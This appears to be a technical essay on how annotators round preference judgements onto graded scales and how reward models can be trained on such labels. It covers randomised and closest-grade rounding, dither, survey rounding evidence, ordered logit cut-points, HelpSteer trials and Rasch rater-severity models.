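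One striking competition can't establish a general rule. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) complains that much of the evidence for crowd wisdom is anecdotes like this one. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) notes that the first explanation that comes to mind is that individual errors are unbiased and cancel. Applying that explanation to annotators assumes that their errors are unbiased and cancel, which is what it is meant to support.

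Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, prove that the median judgment of a growing group converges on the truth if there is an independent fact to discover and the members judge independently, are alike in how they judge, and are competent. Members are competent if each has a better than even chance of not guessing too low, and likewise of not guessing too high. Dietrich and List call these assumptions very unrealistic.

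The ox's weight didn't depend on anyone's taste. The share of a population that prefers one answer is also a fact, so the comparison makes sense if annotators are estimating that share, but not if they are reporting their own preferences. An annotator who hates jokes and ticks "much better" for the plain answer has correctly reported her own preference. She hasn't made an error about the population that someone else's opposite error could cancel.

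Even annotators who do estimate the share may fail the other conditions. The butchers and farmers at Galton's show had a prize to win and long experience with cattle, but some annotators have only their own taste to go on. When the share is 80%, those annotators all guess too low, so neither the mean nor the median can recover it. Annotators at the same company also share guidelines and training, and errors from a habit they all learned there won't cancel out.

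Averaging also requires a suitable scale. Dietrich and List point out that the average of grades such as A, B and C is undefined, and that even numerical grades have a meaningful average only if their scale isn't arbitrary. Temperatures meet this condition, since averaging in Celsius and then converting to Fahrenheit gives the same result as converting first. "Slightly better" doesn't meet it until annotators and developers agree on its number, as the change from 0.60 to 0.48 shows. The median needs only the order of the grades, but it can't replace the share, because if everyone mildly prefers answer 1, the median label is 0.75 and the share is 1.

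Galton also had 787 guesses about one ox, whereas preference datasets usually have one label for each of many thousands of pairs. Errors therefore have to cancel across pairs that the reward model treats as similar. If annotators overestimate how many people like long answers, they repeat the mistake on every pair with a long answer, and the reward model learns to favour length.

Even if annotators are right on average, finer grades may help less than the theory suggests, because individual estimates vary. For example, suppose the share is 0.8, half the annotators estimate 0.6 and half estimate 1, and each rounds her estimate at random. The labels still average 0.8. With three grades, their variance is 0.06, the same as if every annotator knew the share. With five evenly spaced grades, it is 0.0475 instead of the 0.01 it would be if they all knew the share, because more of their disagreement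 shows up in the labels. Going from three grades to five therefore removes about a fifth of the variance, compared with five sixths for annotators who know the share.

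## What changes if the annotator always picks the closest grade?

Suppose an annotator thinks that 60% of people prefer answer 1, and the form has three grades, worth 0, 0.5 and 1. Under randomised rounding, she would tick "about the same" four times out of five and "better" one time in five. Under the closest-grade rule, which seems more natural, she would tick the grade nearest to her judgement, which is always "about the same".

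The rule puts a cut-point halfway between each grade and the next. On the three-grade form the cut-points are 0.25 and 0.75, and with five evenly spaced grades they are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. (Real cut-points may be uneven and may differ between people.)

### Bias instead of noise

We first assume that every annotator knows the preference share and uses it as her judgement, so everyone ticks the same grade. The figures in this table and in the later examples on the rule are calculations, not measurements of annotators.

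| Preference share | Label with two grades | Label with three grades | Label with five grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.65 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A hundred annotators would produce the same label as one, so collecting more labels for a pair doesn't reduce the error. The maximum error is half the gap between grades: 0.5 with two options, 0.25 with three and 0.125 with five. Finer scales therefore reduce bias, whereas under randomised rounding they reduced variance.

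Under this rule, a tie option also hides weak preferences. A share of 0.6 corresponds to a score difference of 0.41. On a two-option form every label is 1, so training exaggerates the difference but puts the answers in the right order. On the three-grade form every label is 0.5, so training gives both answers the same score. Five evenly spaced grades give the same result. If the developer discards ties, the pair contributes nothing to training.

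On the three-grade form, annotators would record a tie whenever the share is between 0.25 and 0.75, even if almost three quarters of people preferred the same answer. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, adding a tie option produced most of the gain from finer grades, but their simulated annotators rounded at random instead of always picking the closest grade. HelpSteer2's form, which has no tie, would keep the direction of a weak preference but could overstate its size. If "slightly better" stands for 0.75, everyone ticks it at a share of 0.6, and the learned difference is 1.10 instead of 0.41.

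A reward model can recover some of the information lost in ties because it learns from many pairs at once. Suppose a tidier layout raises an answer's share by 0.05. Between otherwise equal answers, the share rises from 0.50 to 0.55 and the label stays at 0.5. But if the share would otherwise be 0.72, the layout raises it to 0.77, which is past the cut-point, and the label changes from 0.5 to 1. If shares are spread evenly, 5% of pairs cross each of the two cut-points. Each crossing adds 0.5 to a label, so the average label rises by 0.05, the same amount as the share. A dataset made up mostly of close pairs would have few such crossings.

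An annotator has good reasons to always pick the closest grade. If she knows that the share is 0.6, ticking 0.5 on the three-grade form gives a squared error of 0.01, while randomised rounding gives 0.04 on average. Across evenly spread shares, randomised rounding doubles the average squared error of a single label. It is more accurate than picking the closest grade only when a developer averages at least three labels for the same pair. Picking the closest grade also helps annotators in quality checks based on agreement. Two annotators who round at random at 0.6 agree only 68% of the time, so a company might think they are careless.

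### How noise repairs the rule

Real judgements vary. An annotator might put the share at 0.55 one day and 0.65 the next, and a colleague might put it at 0.7. Let her judgement be $z + u$, where $u$ is a wobble spread evenly between $-\delta/2$ and $\delta/2$, and $\delta$ is the gap between grades. If the share $z$ is between neighbouring grades $a$ and $a + \delta$, she ticks the upper one when her judgement passes the midpoint:

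$$P(\text{upper grade}) = P\!\left(z + u > a + \tfrac{\delta}{2}\right) = \frac{z - a}{\delta}$$

This is the probability that randomised rounding requires. At a share of 0.6 with three grades, her judgements range from 0.35 to 0.85. A fifth of that range is above the cut-point at 0.75, so she ticks the grade 1 with probability 0.2 and the grade 0.5 with probability 0.8, and her labels average 0.6.

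Annotators therefore don't need to randomise their ticks for marginal unbiasedness to hold. They can all pick the closest grade, provided that their judgements centre on the true share and vary by the right amount. If the true share is 0.6 and judgements vary by only ±0.1, they run from 0.5 to 0.7, so every label on the three-grade form is 0.5 and the whole bias remains.

The table shows the average label at a share of 0.6 for different amounts of wobble:

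| Wobble in the judgement | Two grades | Three grades | Five grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ±0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.594 |
| ±0.25 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| ±0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The finer the scale, the less noise it takes to remove the bias. Noise of ±0.1 removes nearly all the bias from the five-grade form but none from the three-grade form.

The same annotators can also be unbiased on one form and biased on another. With a wobble of ±0.25, they average 0.6 on the forms with three and five grades but 0.7 on the two-option form. Liu and colleagues assume that changing the scale introduces no bias, and under the closest-grade rule this depends on how the wobble compares with the gap between grades. (On a two-option form, people may simply tick the answer they prefer, in which case the labels average 0.6 after all.)

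In the earlier example, labels under the Rao-Kupper model came close to the true share because the noise was wide enough to undo most of the rounding.

Engineers deliberately add noise before rounding, a technique called dither. Suppose a printer that can print only black or white dots must reproduce a grey patch that is 60% white. If it rounds every dot to the nearest colour, the whole patch comes out white. If it first adds random noise to each dot, about 60% of the dots come out white, and the patch looks grey from a distance. Lawrence Roberts applied dither to images in his 1961 MIT master's thesis. Sound engineers also use it, because it replaces rounding errors that follow the music, which sound like distortion, with random errors that sound like faint hiss.

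An engineer can match the noise to the gap between levels, but a developer can't control how much an annotator's judgement varies. The form could supply the noise instead, with a question such as "Do at least 70% of people prefer answer 1?" in which the percentage is drawn at random for each annotator. If the percentages are spread evenly from 0 to 100, an annotator who always thinks 60% of people prefer answer 1 will answer yes 60% of the time.

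Dither corrects only the rounding, so any error that annotators share in their judgements remains in the average label.

### When finer grades stop helping

The wobble that removes the bias also makes the labels noisy. This table compares the variance of a single label under randomised rounding, where every annotator knows the share, and under the closest-grade rule with a wobble of ±0.25. The last column averages over all shares except those near 0 and 1, where the end of the scale cuts off part of the wobble.

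| Evenly spaced grades | Randomised rounding, share 0.6 | Closest grade, share 0.6 | Closest grade, average over shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0400 | 0.0400 | 0.0417 |
| 5 | 0.0150 | 0.0213 | 0.0260 |
| 9 | 0.0025 | 0.0228 | 0.0221 |
| Continuous slider | 0 | 0.0208 | 0.0208 |

Going from three grades to five nearly halves the variance at 0.6, from 0.040 to 0.021. After that there is little left to gain, because the wobble alone contributes 0.0208. (Nine grades do slightly worse than five at this particular share, which happens to suit the five-grade scale.) The last column follows a simple formula:

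$$\text{average variance} = \mathrm{Var}(u) + \frac{\delta^2}{12}$$

More grades shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged. With randomised rounding of a known share, the average variance is $\delta^2/6$, which falls towards zero as the grades get finer. The benefit of a very fine scale therefore depends on annotators having precise judgements to report.

If the wobble is this large, a developer with five grades gains more from a second annotator than from any number of extra grades. Averaging two independent labels halves the variance, from 0.026 to 0.013, while a perfect slider reduces it only to 0.021.

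A wobble wider than the gap between grades also creates a new bias near the ends of the scale. At a share of 0.95, judgements would run from 0.7 to 1.2, but the annotator can't tick anything above 1. Labels average 0.91 on the five-grade form but still average 0.95 on the three-grade form.

### Do people match or maximise?

Psychologists have studied a similar contrast in guessing games. *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow* (Koehler and James, 2014) describes a game with ten pairs of cups, one green and one red in each pair. For each pair, the experimenter rolls a die with seven green faces and three red ones, then hides a coin under the cup of that colour. Players guess where each coin is and keep the ones they find. Someone who guesses green every time, called a maximiser, is right 70% of the time on average. Someone who guesses green seven times and red three times, a strategy called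 probability matching, is right only 58% of the time on average.

Matching resembles randomised rounding on a two-option form. If an annotator thinks 70% of people prefer answer 1, she ticks it seven times in ten under matching and every time under the closest-grade rule.

Both habits are common, and they were the two most popular strategies in the cups game. Rubinstein (2002) asked students to guess the colours of cards in five envelopes, drawn from a deck of 100 in which green was the most common colour, with 36 cards. Green was the guess for all five envelopes for 42% of students in a class of 50 and 38% in a class of 74, while about 30% guessed a mixture that matched the deck. West and Stanovich (2003), in *Is probability matching smart?*, tested 1,557 students and found that maximisers were not the majority.

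But many people who match seem to do so because they haven't thought of maximising. When Koehler and James described both strategies to players after the cups game, over 40% of those who had matched said maximising was better. In another experiment they review, people maximised 43% of the time when told to treat the card task as a test of statistical competence and to reconsider their guesses, compared with 15% in a control group.

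People also maximise more with practice, at least when they learn how well they did. Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy (2002), in *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice*, found that large payments, regular feedback and long training each contributed to maximising. Six of 16 participants became strict maximisers in an experiment with 300 guesses, and 8 of 12 did in one with 1,800. Annotators may label thousands of pairs, but usually nobody tells them what share of the population agreed with them, so they may not learn to maximise in the same way.

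The most relevant finding for annotation is probably that people match much less when each guess is about something new. Koehler and James gave one group the same game of chance ten times and another group ten different games, such as a wheel of fortune and a draw from a bingo cage. The odds were always 70% to 30%. With the repeated game, 38% of people matched exactly and 44% maximised. With different games, only 3% matched and 70% maximised. Koehler and James explain that a repeated game makes people expect seven of one outcome and three of the other, a pattern they then copy in their guesses.

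An annotator's work looks more like the ten different games. She compares packing lists, then proofs, then apologies to a landlord, and has no obvious reason to choose the less popular answer on some pairs to keep her proportions right. This favours the closest-grade rule over deliberate randomising. But the evidence is indirect because these players knew the odds and were guessing chance outcomes, some of them for money. An annotator has to form her own judgement, and these experiments don't show how much that judgement varies.

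### How people round probabilities

Surveys provide better evidence on how people turn a vague judgement into a number. The Health and Retirement Study, a large American survey of people over 50, asks for the percent chance of events such as living to 75 or leaving an inheritance. Respondents can give any whole number from 0 to 100, but most answers are multiples of 5 or 10. Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, found strong evidence of rounding, with some people rounding much more coarsely than others.

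They therefore propose inferring each person's rounding habit from all her answers and treating each answer as a range. If someone always answers in tens, her 70 could mean anything from 65 to 75. This assumes that people round to the nearest value they use, which is the closest-grade rule with a personal set of grades. Lillard and Willis suggested a rule even closer to a three-grade form in 2001, in which people have a range of probabilities in mind and report whichever of 0, 50 and 100 is closest to the most likely one. However, Dominitz and Manski had reported in 1997 that most of their respondents rounded to the nearest 5.

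In *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018) found that these habits were stable across seven rounds of the survey between 2002 and 2014, each with 22 to 38 probability questions. About half of the respondents gave finer answers near the ends of the scale than in the middle (25 to 75), and only about 5% did the reverse. People with more education and higher cognitive scores rounded less.

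If annotators round like this, they will be least precise about close pairs, where the closest-grade rule already hides weak preferences. Someone who thinks 60% of people prefer answer 1 may report 50 even on a form that allows 60. A slider might not fix this. In *The visual analog rating scale of health-related quality of life*, 89% of scores on a 0-to-100 health scale ended in 0 and another 9% ended in 5, so most people used the scale as if it had about eleven grades.

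Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin, cited by Giustinelli and colleagues, proposed that a "50" may also mean that the respondent has no idea. An annotator who ticks "about the same" for that reason isn't rounding a judgement of 0.6 or any other number.

These patterns show that people round, but a single answer doesn't show whether someone would round the same way again. Testing that requires the same person's answers to the same question on two scales. De Bresser (2016), in *Test-Retest Reliability of Subjective Survival Expectations*, used such data from a Dutch household panel. People gave their chance of living to a certain age on a scale from 0 to 100 in one survey and from 0 to 10 in another, usually within a few weeks. The comparison covers 2,187 matched pairs of questionnaires.

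If people had steady judgements and always picked the closest grade, their two answers would always be consistent, so someone who answered 63 on the long scale would answer 6 on the short one. Only 24% to 37% of pairs were consistent in this way, depending on the age in the question. Randomised rounding of a steady judgement would keep the two answers within ten points of each other, but de Bresser had to allow differences of up to ten points before more than 40% of pairs counted as consistent. When each answer was allowed an error of ten points, 70% to 80% did. People whose self-rated health hadn't changed were no more consistent than others, so the differences probably reflect noisy answers more than changed beliefs.

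An error of ten points in each answer corresponds roughly to the ±0.1 wobble in the earlier example. At a share of 0.6, that wobble leaves the three-grade form fully biased, while labels on the five-grade form average 0.594. The correlations between the surveys suggest a larger wobble, because they include the people whose answers changed most. With a correlation of about 0.6 and a standard deviation of 23 points, independent errors would have a standard deviation of about 15 points. If those errors are normally distributed, labels at a share of 0.6 would average 0.574 with three grades and 0.600 with five.

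Either estimate supports five grades over three for weak preferences, if annotators pick the closest grade and their judgements are about as noisy as people's judgements of their own health. The second condition is doubtful, because people have thought about their health for years, while an annotator may have spent two minutes on a pair of answers. More noise would also bring the three-grade form closer to the truth.

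The Dutch data also show a difference that rounding can't explain. For the questions about living to 85 and 90, average answers were about ten points higher on the short scale, but rounding to the nearest ten can move an average by at most five points. The short-scale survey asked 14 other questions about health and habits first, which may have affected people's answers, so the scale itself may not be responsible. Still, the same people gave different answers on average to nearly the same question on two scales, and Liu and colleagues assume that this doesn't happen with preference labels.

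### A test on preference labels

No one seems to have directly tested the two rules on preference labels. A test would need the same people to grade the same pairs on both a three-grade form and a five-grade form, with instructions that define each grade as a population share. Holding the two sessions a few weeks apart would make people less likely to remember their first answers.

The researchers would first need pairs with a known share. They could ask 400 other people which answer they prefer, which would fix a share of 0.6 to within a standard error of about 0.024. The rules then predict these labels:

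| How annotators tick at a share of 0.6 | Three grades | Five grades |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised rounding | 0.5 (80%), 1 (20%) | 0.5 (60%), 0.75 (40%) |
| Closest grade, no wobble | 0.5 (100%) | 0.5 (100%) |
| Closest grade, wobble of ±0.1 | 0.5 (100%) | 0.5 (62.5%), 0.75 (37.5%) |
| Closest grade, wobble of ±0.25 | 0.5 (80%), 1 (20%) | 0.25 (5%), 0.5 (50%), 0.75 (45%) |

The researchers could distinguish all four cases only by using both forms. On the three-grade form, randomised rounding looks exactly like the closest-grade rule with the wider wobble. On the five-grade form, it looks almost the same as the closest-grade rule with the narrower wobble.

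Comparing the average labels on the two forms could reveal the narrower wobble, since the averages would be 0.5 and 0.594. The comparison is useful even if annotators misjudge the share, because randomised rounding gives the same average on both forms whatever the judgements are.

The wider wobble is harder to detect. On the five-grade form, randomised rounding uses two adjacent grades. The closest-grade rule also uses a third, 0.25, but only for 5% of ticks, so it would take about 60 annotators to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Pairs with a share of 0.55 would work better, since 15% of ticks would fall on 0.25. Careless annotators would also tick 0.25 sometimes, but they would tick 0 about as often, and the wobble never produces a 0 at these shares.

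Giving both forms to the same people also shows where the wobble comes from. If it is a stable difference between people, an annotator who puts the share at 0.8 in the first session will do so again in the second. At a true share of 0.6, everyone who ticks 1 on the three-grade form must then tick 0.75 on the five-grade form. If each person's judgement wobbles afresh at every look, only 45% of them will, and under randomised rounding only 40%. Telling 45% from 40% would take several hundred annotators who tick 1 on the three-grade form, so the researchers would still need the third grade to distinguish a fresh wobble from randomised rounding.

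## Can an annotator's cut-points be learned from the labels?

Under the closest-grade rule, each cut-point lies halfway between two grades, so its position depends on the numbers the developer assigned to those grades. Statisticians usually treat the cut-points as unknown instead and estimate the positions that best explain the labels, so nobody has to decide in advance how much better "slightly better" is.

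### The ordered logit model

In the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator perceives the score difference $s = r_1 - r_2$ plus random noise, and picks answer 1 if the total is above zero. The ordered logit model adds more cut-points. The noisy difference falls into one of several intervals, and the interval decides the grade. Number the grades from 1 ("answer 2 is much better") to $K$ ("answer 1 is much better"), and let $\zeta_k$ be the cut-point between grades $k$ and $k+1$. Then

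$$P(\text{grade } k) = \sigma(\zeta_k - s) - \sigma(\zeta_{k-1} - s)$$

with $\zeta_0 = -\infty$ and $\zeta_K = +\infty$. A single cut-point at zero gives the Bradley-Terry model, and a pair at $-c$ and $c$ gives the Rao-Kupper model of ties. Normal noise turns the model into the ordered probit, with $\Phi$ in place of $\sigma$.

Suppose a form has five grades, with cut-points at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2. (These are close to the halfway cut-points of the closest-grade rule, since shares of 0.625 and 0.875 correspond to score differences of 0.51 and 1.95.) For a pair with a score difference of 1.39, or a share of 80%, the model predicts:

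| Grade | Noisy difference | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 much better | above 2 | 35% |
| Answer 1 slightly better | 0.5 to 2 | 36% |
| About the same | −0.5 to 0.5 | 16% |
| Answer 2 slightly better | −2 to −0.5 | 10% |
| Answer 2 much better | below −2 | 3% |

A developer who turned these grades into evenly spaced soft labels would get an average label of 0.72 and a learned difference of 0.97. The ordered logit model recovers 1.39 because it finds the difference that makes the observed mix of grades most likely, without assigning a number to each grade.

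Training estimates the cut-points from how often annotators use each grade. For example, if annotators mark 24% of evenly matched pairs as ties, the tie interval must run from about −0.5 to 0.5. The score differences are also unknown, so training fits them at the same time, and both are measured in units set by the noise.

The hand-set margins, loss weights and soft labels need a number for every grade before training starts. The ordered logit model also treats the strongest grade differently from the rest, which none of the hand-set methods does. If every label for a pair is "slightly better", the ordered logit loss is lowest at the middle of that grade's interval, which is 1.25 here. If every label is "much better", the interval has no upper end, so the loss keeps falling as the difference grows.

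Learned cut-points don't solve the problem of honest labels with the wrong average. In the earlier example, four people tick "slightly better" for answer 1 and one ticks "much better" for answer 2. With the cut-points above, the best-fitting score difference is 0.70, which implies that 67% of people prefer answer 1, when 80% actually do. The model assumes that all five people perceive the same difference apart from noise, so one strong dissent lowers its estimate of that difference.

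### What a finer scale is worth under this model

The ordered logit model gives a different answer from Liu and colleagues' theory about where extra grades help. Fisher information measures how precisely a label pins down the score difference, and a label with twice the information does the work of two. With $F_k = \sigma(\zeta_k - s)$, the information in one label is

$$I = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (F_k - F_{k-1})(F_k + F_{k-1} - 1)^2$$

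A two-option label has Fisher information $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of choosing answer 1, and a label on an infinitely fine scale has 1/3. The next table shows how many two-option labels give as much information as one graded label, if the cut-points are known. The three-grade form has cut-points at ±0.5, and the five-grade form adds two more at ±2.

| Share preferring answer 1 | Three grades | Five grades | Infinitely fine scale |
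|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.17 | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| 80% | 1.33 | 1.89 | 2.08 |
| 95% | 1.55 | 4.3 | 7.0 |

Under randomised rounding, a tie option removes all the noise from an evenly split pair. In this model, it adds only as much information as collecting 17% more labels would, and no scale can add more than the equivalent of a third more labels. The gain is smaller because the annotators don't know that the pair is evenly split. Each has one noisy impression of it and chooses a tie only if that impression is near zero.

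The gain is largest for lopsided pairs, where nearly all two-option labels agree and only the grades show how large the difference is. A developer who believes this model would therefore add strong grades before adding a tie. The strong grades help only if the size of the difference matters, because a few two-option labels are enough to order a lopsided pair correctly.

### A trial on the HelpSteer labels

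Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models with learned cut-points on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, starting from Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B. The combined HelpSteer labels have seven levels, so there are six cut-points. In the symmetric version, the three cut-points on one side of zero mirror the three on the other. The free version learns all six separately. A third version uses no probabilities and instead adds up a penalty for each cut-point, which grows as the score difference moves further onto the wrong side of that cut-point.

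They suggest that free cut-points might capture a human asymmetry, such as being more cautious about strong praise than strong criticism. But an annotator who ticks "much better" for one answer is also criticising the other. If the form shows the answers in random order, the only asymmetry left to learn is a preference for the first or second position.

All three versions need regularisation, a penalty that stops the parameters from growing. Suppose a pair labelled "slightly better" has a score difference of 1.25, in the middle of an interval from 0.5 to 2. The model gives that label a probability of 36%. Doubling every score and cut-point keeps the pair in the right interval but raises the probability to 64%, and multiplying them by ten instead raises it to 99.9%. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the model sorts every training pair into the right interval, such scaling always lowers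 the loss, so no finite solution is best. In their unpenalised HelpSteer3 run, the scores and cut-points kept growing throughout training, even though real labels conflict, which should limit the growth. They therefore add $\lambda \sum_k \zeta_k^2$ to the loss, with $\lambda$ usually between 0.1 and 5.

The learned cut-points are hard to interpret as a record of people's habits because the penalty makes their positions depend partly on $\lambda$. In addition, HelpSteer2's zeros are averages of other grades, so the two cut-points around zero describe the averaging rather than anything an annotator did.

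The symmetric version did best overall. These are average scores across the six combinations of dataset and base model, on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests reward models on subtle differences and style:

| Training loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.754 | 0.628 |
| Weighted by strength | 0.768 | 0.620 |
| Soft labels | 0.738 | 0.599 |
| Learned cut-points, symmetric | 0.785 | 0.638 |
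| Learned cut-points, free | 0.751 | 0.601 |
| Penalty for every cut-point | 0.753 | 0.607 |

Individual results varied a good deal around the averages. With HelpSteer2 and Llama, the symmetric version scored 0.843 on RewardBench, against 0.802 for the margin, the best of the hand-set methods. With Mistral it lost to the weighted loss, 0.779 to 0.800, and with Zephyr it lost to soft labels, 0.768 to 0.807. Across both datasets and both benchmarks, it beat the best hand-set method in seven of twelve comparisons. Because a developer doesn't know in advance which hand-set method will be best, the symmetric version still looks like the safest single choice.

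Each result comes from one training run. When Afsharrad and colleagues retrained the Llama model with altered labels, its RewardBench average ranged from 0.808 to 0.846, and they described those differences as not meaningful. That range spans 0.038, so a lead of 0.041 is only just convincing. The free version's poor results look more like unstable training than a finding about people, because three extra parameters should do little harm with 8,677 training pairs.

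### Predicting the grade

A cut-point model also predicts which grade a pair will get. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, the symmetric version with Llama predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. The paper's main text also gives figures of about 55% and 85%, which come from HelpSteer3's validation data, according to the appendix.

An exact score of 29.7% is modest. Zeros made up 22% of Wang and colleagues' HelpSteer2 samples, so predicting 0 for every pair would score about 22% if the test pairs are similar. The model scored 60.2% on the training pairs, which suggests that it memorised many of the labels.

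Afsharrad and colleagues also froze the reward models trained with hand-set methods and fitted cut-points to their scores. Among these models, the highest exact accuracy on held-out levels was 16.1%, and the highest accuracy within one level was 48.7%. They conclude that developers have to learn the scores and cut-points together. However, the frozen soft-label model was exactly right on only 14.7% of its own training pairs, probably worse than always predicting 0. Well-fitted cut-points should rarely do so badly, so the comparison may exaggerate the benefit of joint training.

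When the model with learned cut-points ranked a RewardBench pair wrongly, it did so by 0.50 points on average, compared with 3.83 for plain Bradley-Terry training. Afsharrad and colleagues call this an 87% reduction in the severity of errors, but the two models' scores aren't on the same scale. The penalty on the cut-points also keeps the scores small, and the plain model has no such penalty. Dividing all the plain model's scores by eight would shrink its errors by about as much without changing any ranking. The drop in the number of errors, from 433 to 282, is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the scale.

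### Why shifted labels do little harm

To imitate annotators with badly placed cut-points, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels one level up or down with equal probability, staying within the scale. When they moved every label, the RewardBench average was 0.846, compared with 0.843 for the original labels. Replacing labels with random grades instead lowered the average to 0.804 when a quarter were replaced, 0.757 when half were, and 0.532, close to guessing, when all were.

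The shifts are harmless mainly because no label that favours answer 1 ends up favouring answer 2. A 3 becomes a 2 or stays a 3, a 2 becomes a 1 or a 3, and a 1 becomes a 0 or a 2. The shifts also go both ways, so they largely cancel across similar pairs. Finally, RewardBench only tests whether the better answer scores higher.

Afsharrad and colleagues call these shifts systematic and say the learned cut-points absorb them, but shifts decided by a coin toss for each label are random noise. A real habit would push all of a person's labels the same way. If every annotator inflated her grades by one level, learned cut-points could move inwards to compensate, at least until the top grades merged. If only some annotators did so, one shared set of cut-points would fit neither group.

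### Same judgement, different cut-points

Suppose two annotators perceive the same differences between answers, without noise. The bold annotator has cut-points at ±0.25 and ±1, and the cautious one has them at ±0.75 and ±3.

| Perceived difference | Bold annotator ticks | Cautious annotator ticks |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Answer 1 much better | Answer 1 slightly better |
| 1.5 | Answer 1 much better | Answer 1 slightly better |
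| 0.5 | Answer 1 slightly better | About the same |
| −0.5 | Answer 2 slightly better | About the same |
| −1.5 | Answer 2 much better | Answer 2 slightly better |

The two annotators never choose the same grade, so a quality check that counts exact matches would measure their agreement as zero. Yet neither ever prefers an answer that the other rejects.

Their habits also affect what a reward model learns. If both annotators label many pairs with a true difference of 1.39, with the usual logistic noise and evenly spaced soft labels, the model learns a difference of 1.25 from the bold annotator and 0.74 from the cautious one. This does limited damage if they share the work evenly, but if the bold annotator labels all the code and the cautious one all the essays, the model learns that good code matters more than good writing.

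If the weaker grades in HelpSteer3's multilingual part come from its annotators' habits, a model with shared cut-points will wrongly attribute them to the answers.

### Severity and response style

Researchers in educational testing have dealt with similar habits for decades, because a student's essay mark depends partly on who marks it. Their standard tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre introduced in 1989. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, write it this way for comments that people rate on several questions:

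$$\log \frac{P(\text{option } k)}{P(\text{option } k-1)} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the level of comment $n$ on whatever the questions measure, $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of question $i$, $\alpha_j$ is the severity of rater $j$, and $\tau_k$ is the threshold for option $k$. If one rater is one point more severe than another, their odds of choosing each option over the one below it are 37% of the other rater's. The formula compares neighbouring options, while the ordered logit model compares all the options above a cut-point with all those below it.

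Others have applied the same model to ratings of AI output. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits it to ratings of summaries and estimates how severe each rater is. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, use it to separate the quality of the output from the raters' habits.

Severity matters less when people compare answers, because a harsh rater marks both answers down and the difference between them stays the same. The distance of a person's cut-points from zero matters more. Psychologists call a preference for the ends of a scale an extreme response style, which the bold annotator shows, and a preference for its centre a middle response style, which the cautious annotator shows.

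An ordered logit model can represent such styles by stretching the shared cut-points for each annotator $j$:

$$\zeta_{jk} = e^{\gamma_j}\,\zeta_k, \qquad \gamma_j \sim N(0, \omega^2)$$

A positive $\gamma_j$ moves her cut-points outwards and makes her ticks more moderate. If the shared cut-points are ±0.5 and ±2, the bold annotator's stretch is 0.5 and the cautious one's is 1.5. The second part of the formula makes the model hierarchical by treating annotators as draws from a population. If an annotator has few labels, her estimated stretch stays close to the average until there is enough evidence in her labels that she differs.

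People also differ in consistency. According to *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), extended versions of the Rasch model allow for response styles and shifts in severity but still assume that all raters are equally consistent, while "generalized" versions relax most of these assumptions. For preference labels, that would mean giving each annotator their own noise scale as well as their own cut-points.

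In another family, hierarchical rater models, each piece of work has a true category, which raters detect with varying skill. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) points out that the basic Rasch version, by contrast, treats all judges as competent and lets only their severity differ. A true category makes sense if one answer gives the wrong dose of a medicine, but less sense for jokes, where an annotator who disagrees with the others hasn't failed to detect anything.

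### Options that people don't use in order

*Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) applies Rasch models to the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 annotators labeled 50,070 social media comments. Annotators answered ten questions about each comment they labeled, from its general sentiment to whether it called for genocide. Nine questions had five options, and the last, on whether the comment was hate speech, had three.

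Sachdeva and Boudol report that a recoding which improved the measurement left only the questions on sentiment and respect with all five options. It reduced the questions on insults and on attacking or defending a group to four options and the one on humiliation to three. The other five questions, including those on violence and genocide, became yes-or-no.

The usual sign of trouble is a disordered threshold, where $\tau_k$ is lower than the threshold before it. Suppose there are three options and the other terms of the formula cancel for a particular comment. With thresholds of −1 and 1, people choose the lowest, middle and highest options 21%, 58% and 21% of the time. With thresholds of 1 and −1, the proportions are 42%, 16% and 42%, and the middle option is never the most likely choice for any comment. This can happen even if people read the options in the intended order, because they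 may see the question as having two answers, as seems natural for a call to genocide.

An ordered logit model wouldn't show this warning sign, because its cut-points stay in order by construction. An option that few people use just gets a narrow interval. A developer with separate labels from each annotator could fit both kinds of model and check whether annotators distinguish "better" from "much better". The Llama 3 team treated its top two grades as the same, and this test could show whether doing so lost information.

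Hate speech ratings aren't preference comparisons, and these questions cover extreme content that most comments don't contain. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that five printed options give five usable grades.

### Telling a habit from a preference

If one annotator ticks "much better" on 50% of her pairs and another on 20%, the difference may come from their habits or from the pairs they saw. Developers can rule out the second explanation by assigning pairs at random, or by having the annotators label some of the same pairs. The hate speech project used a reference set of 70 comments, with more than 200 annotations each, to put thousands of annotators on one scale even though they otherwise saw different comments.

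Pairs that two annotators both labeled also show whether they disagree about which answer is better. Symmetric cut-points can turn "much better" into "about the same", but they can't turn a preference for answer 1 into one for answer 2. If the annotators choose opposite answers more often than noise would produce, they have different preferences. The pattern across pairs also helps separate grading habits from preferences, because a habit of grading mildly affects all of a person's grades, while a dislike of jokes affects only the pairs that contain jokes.

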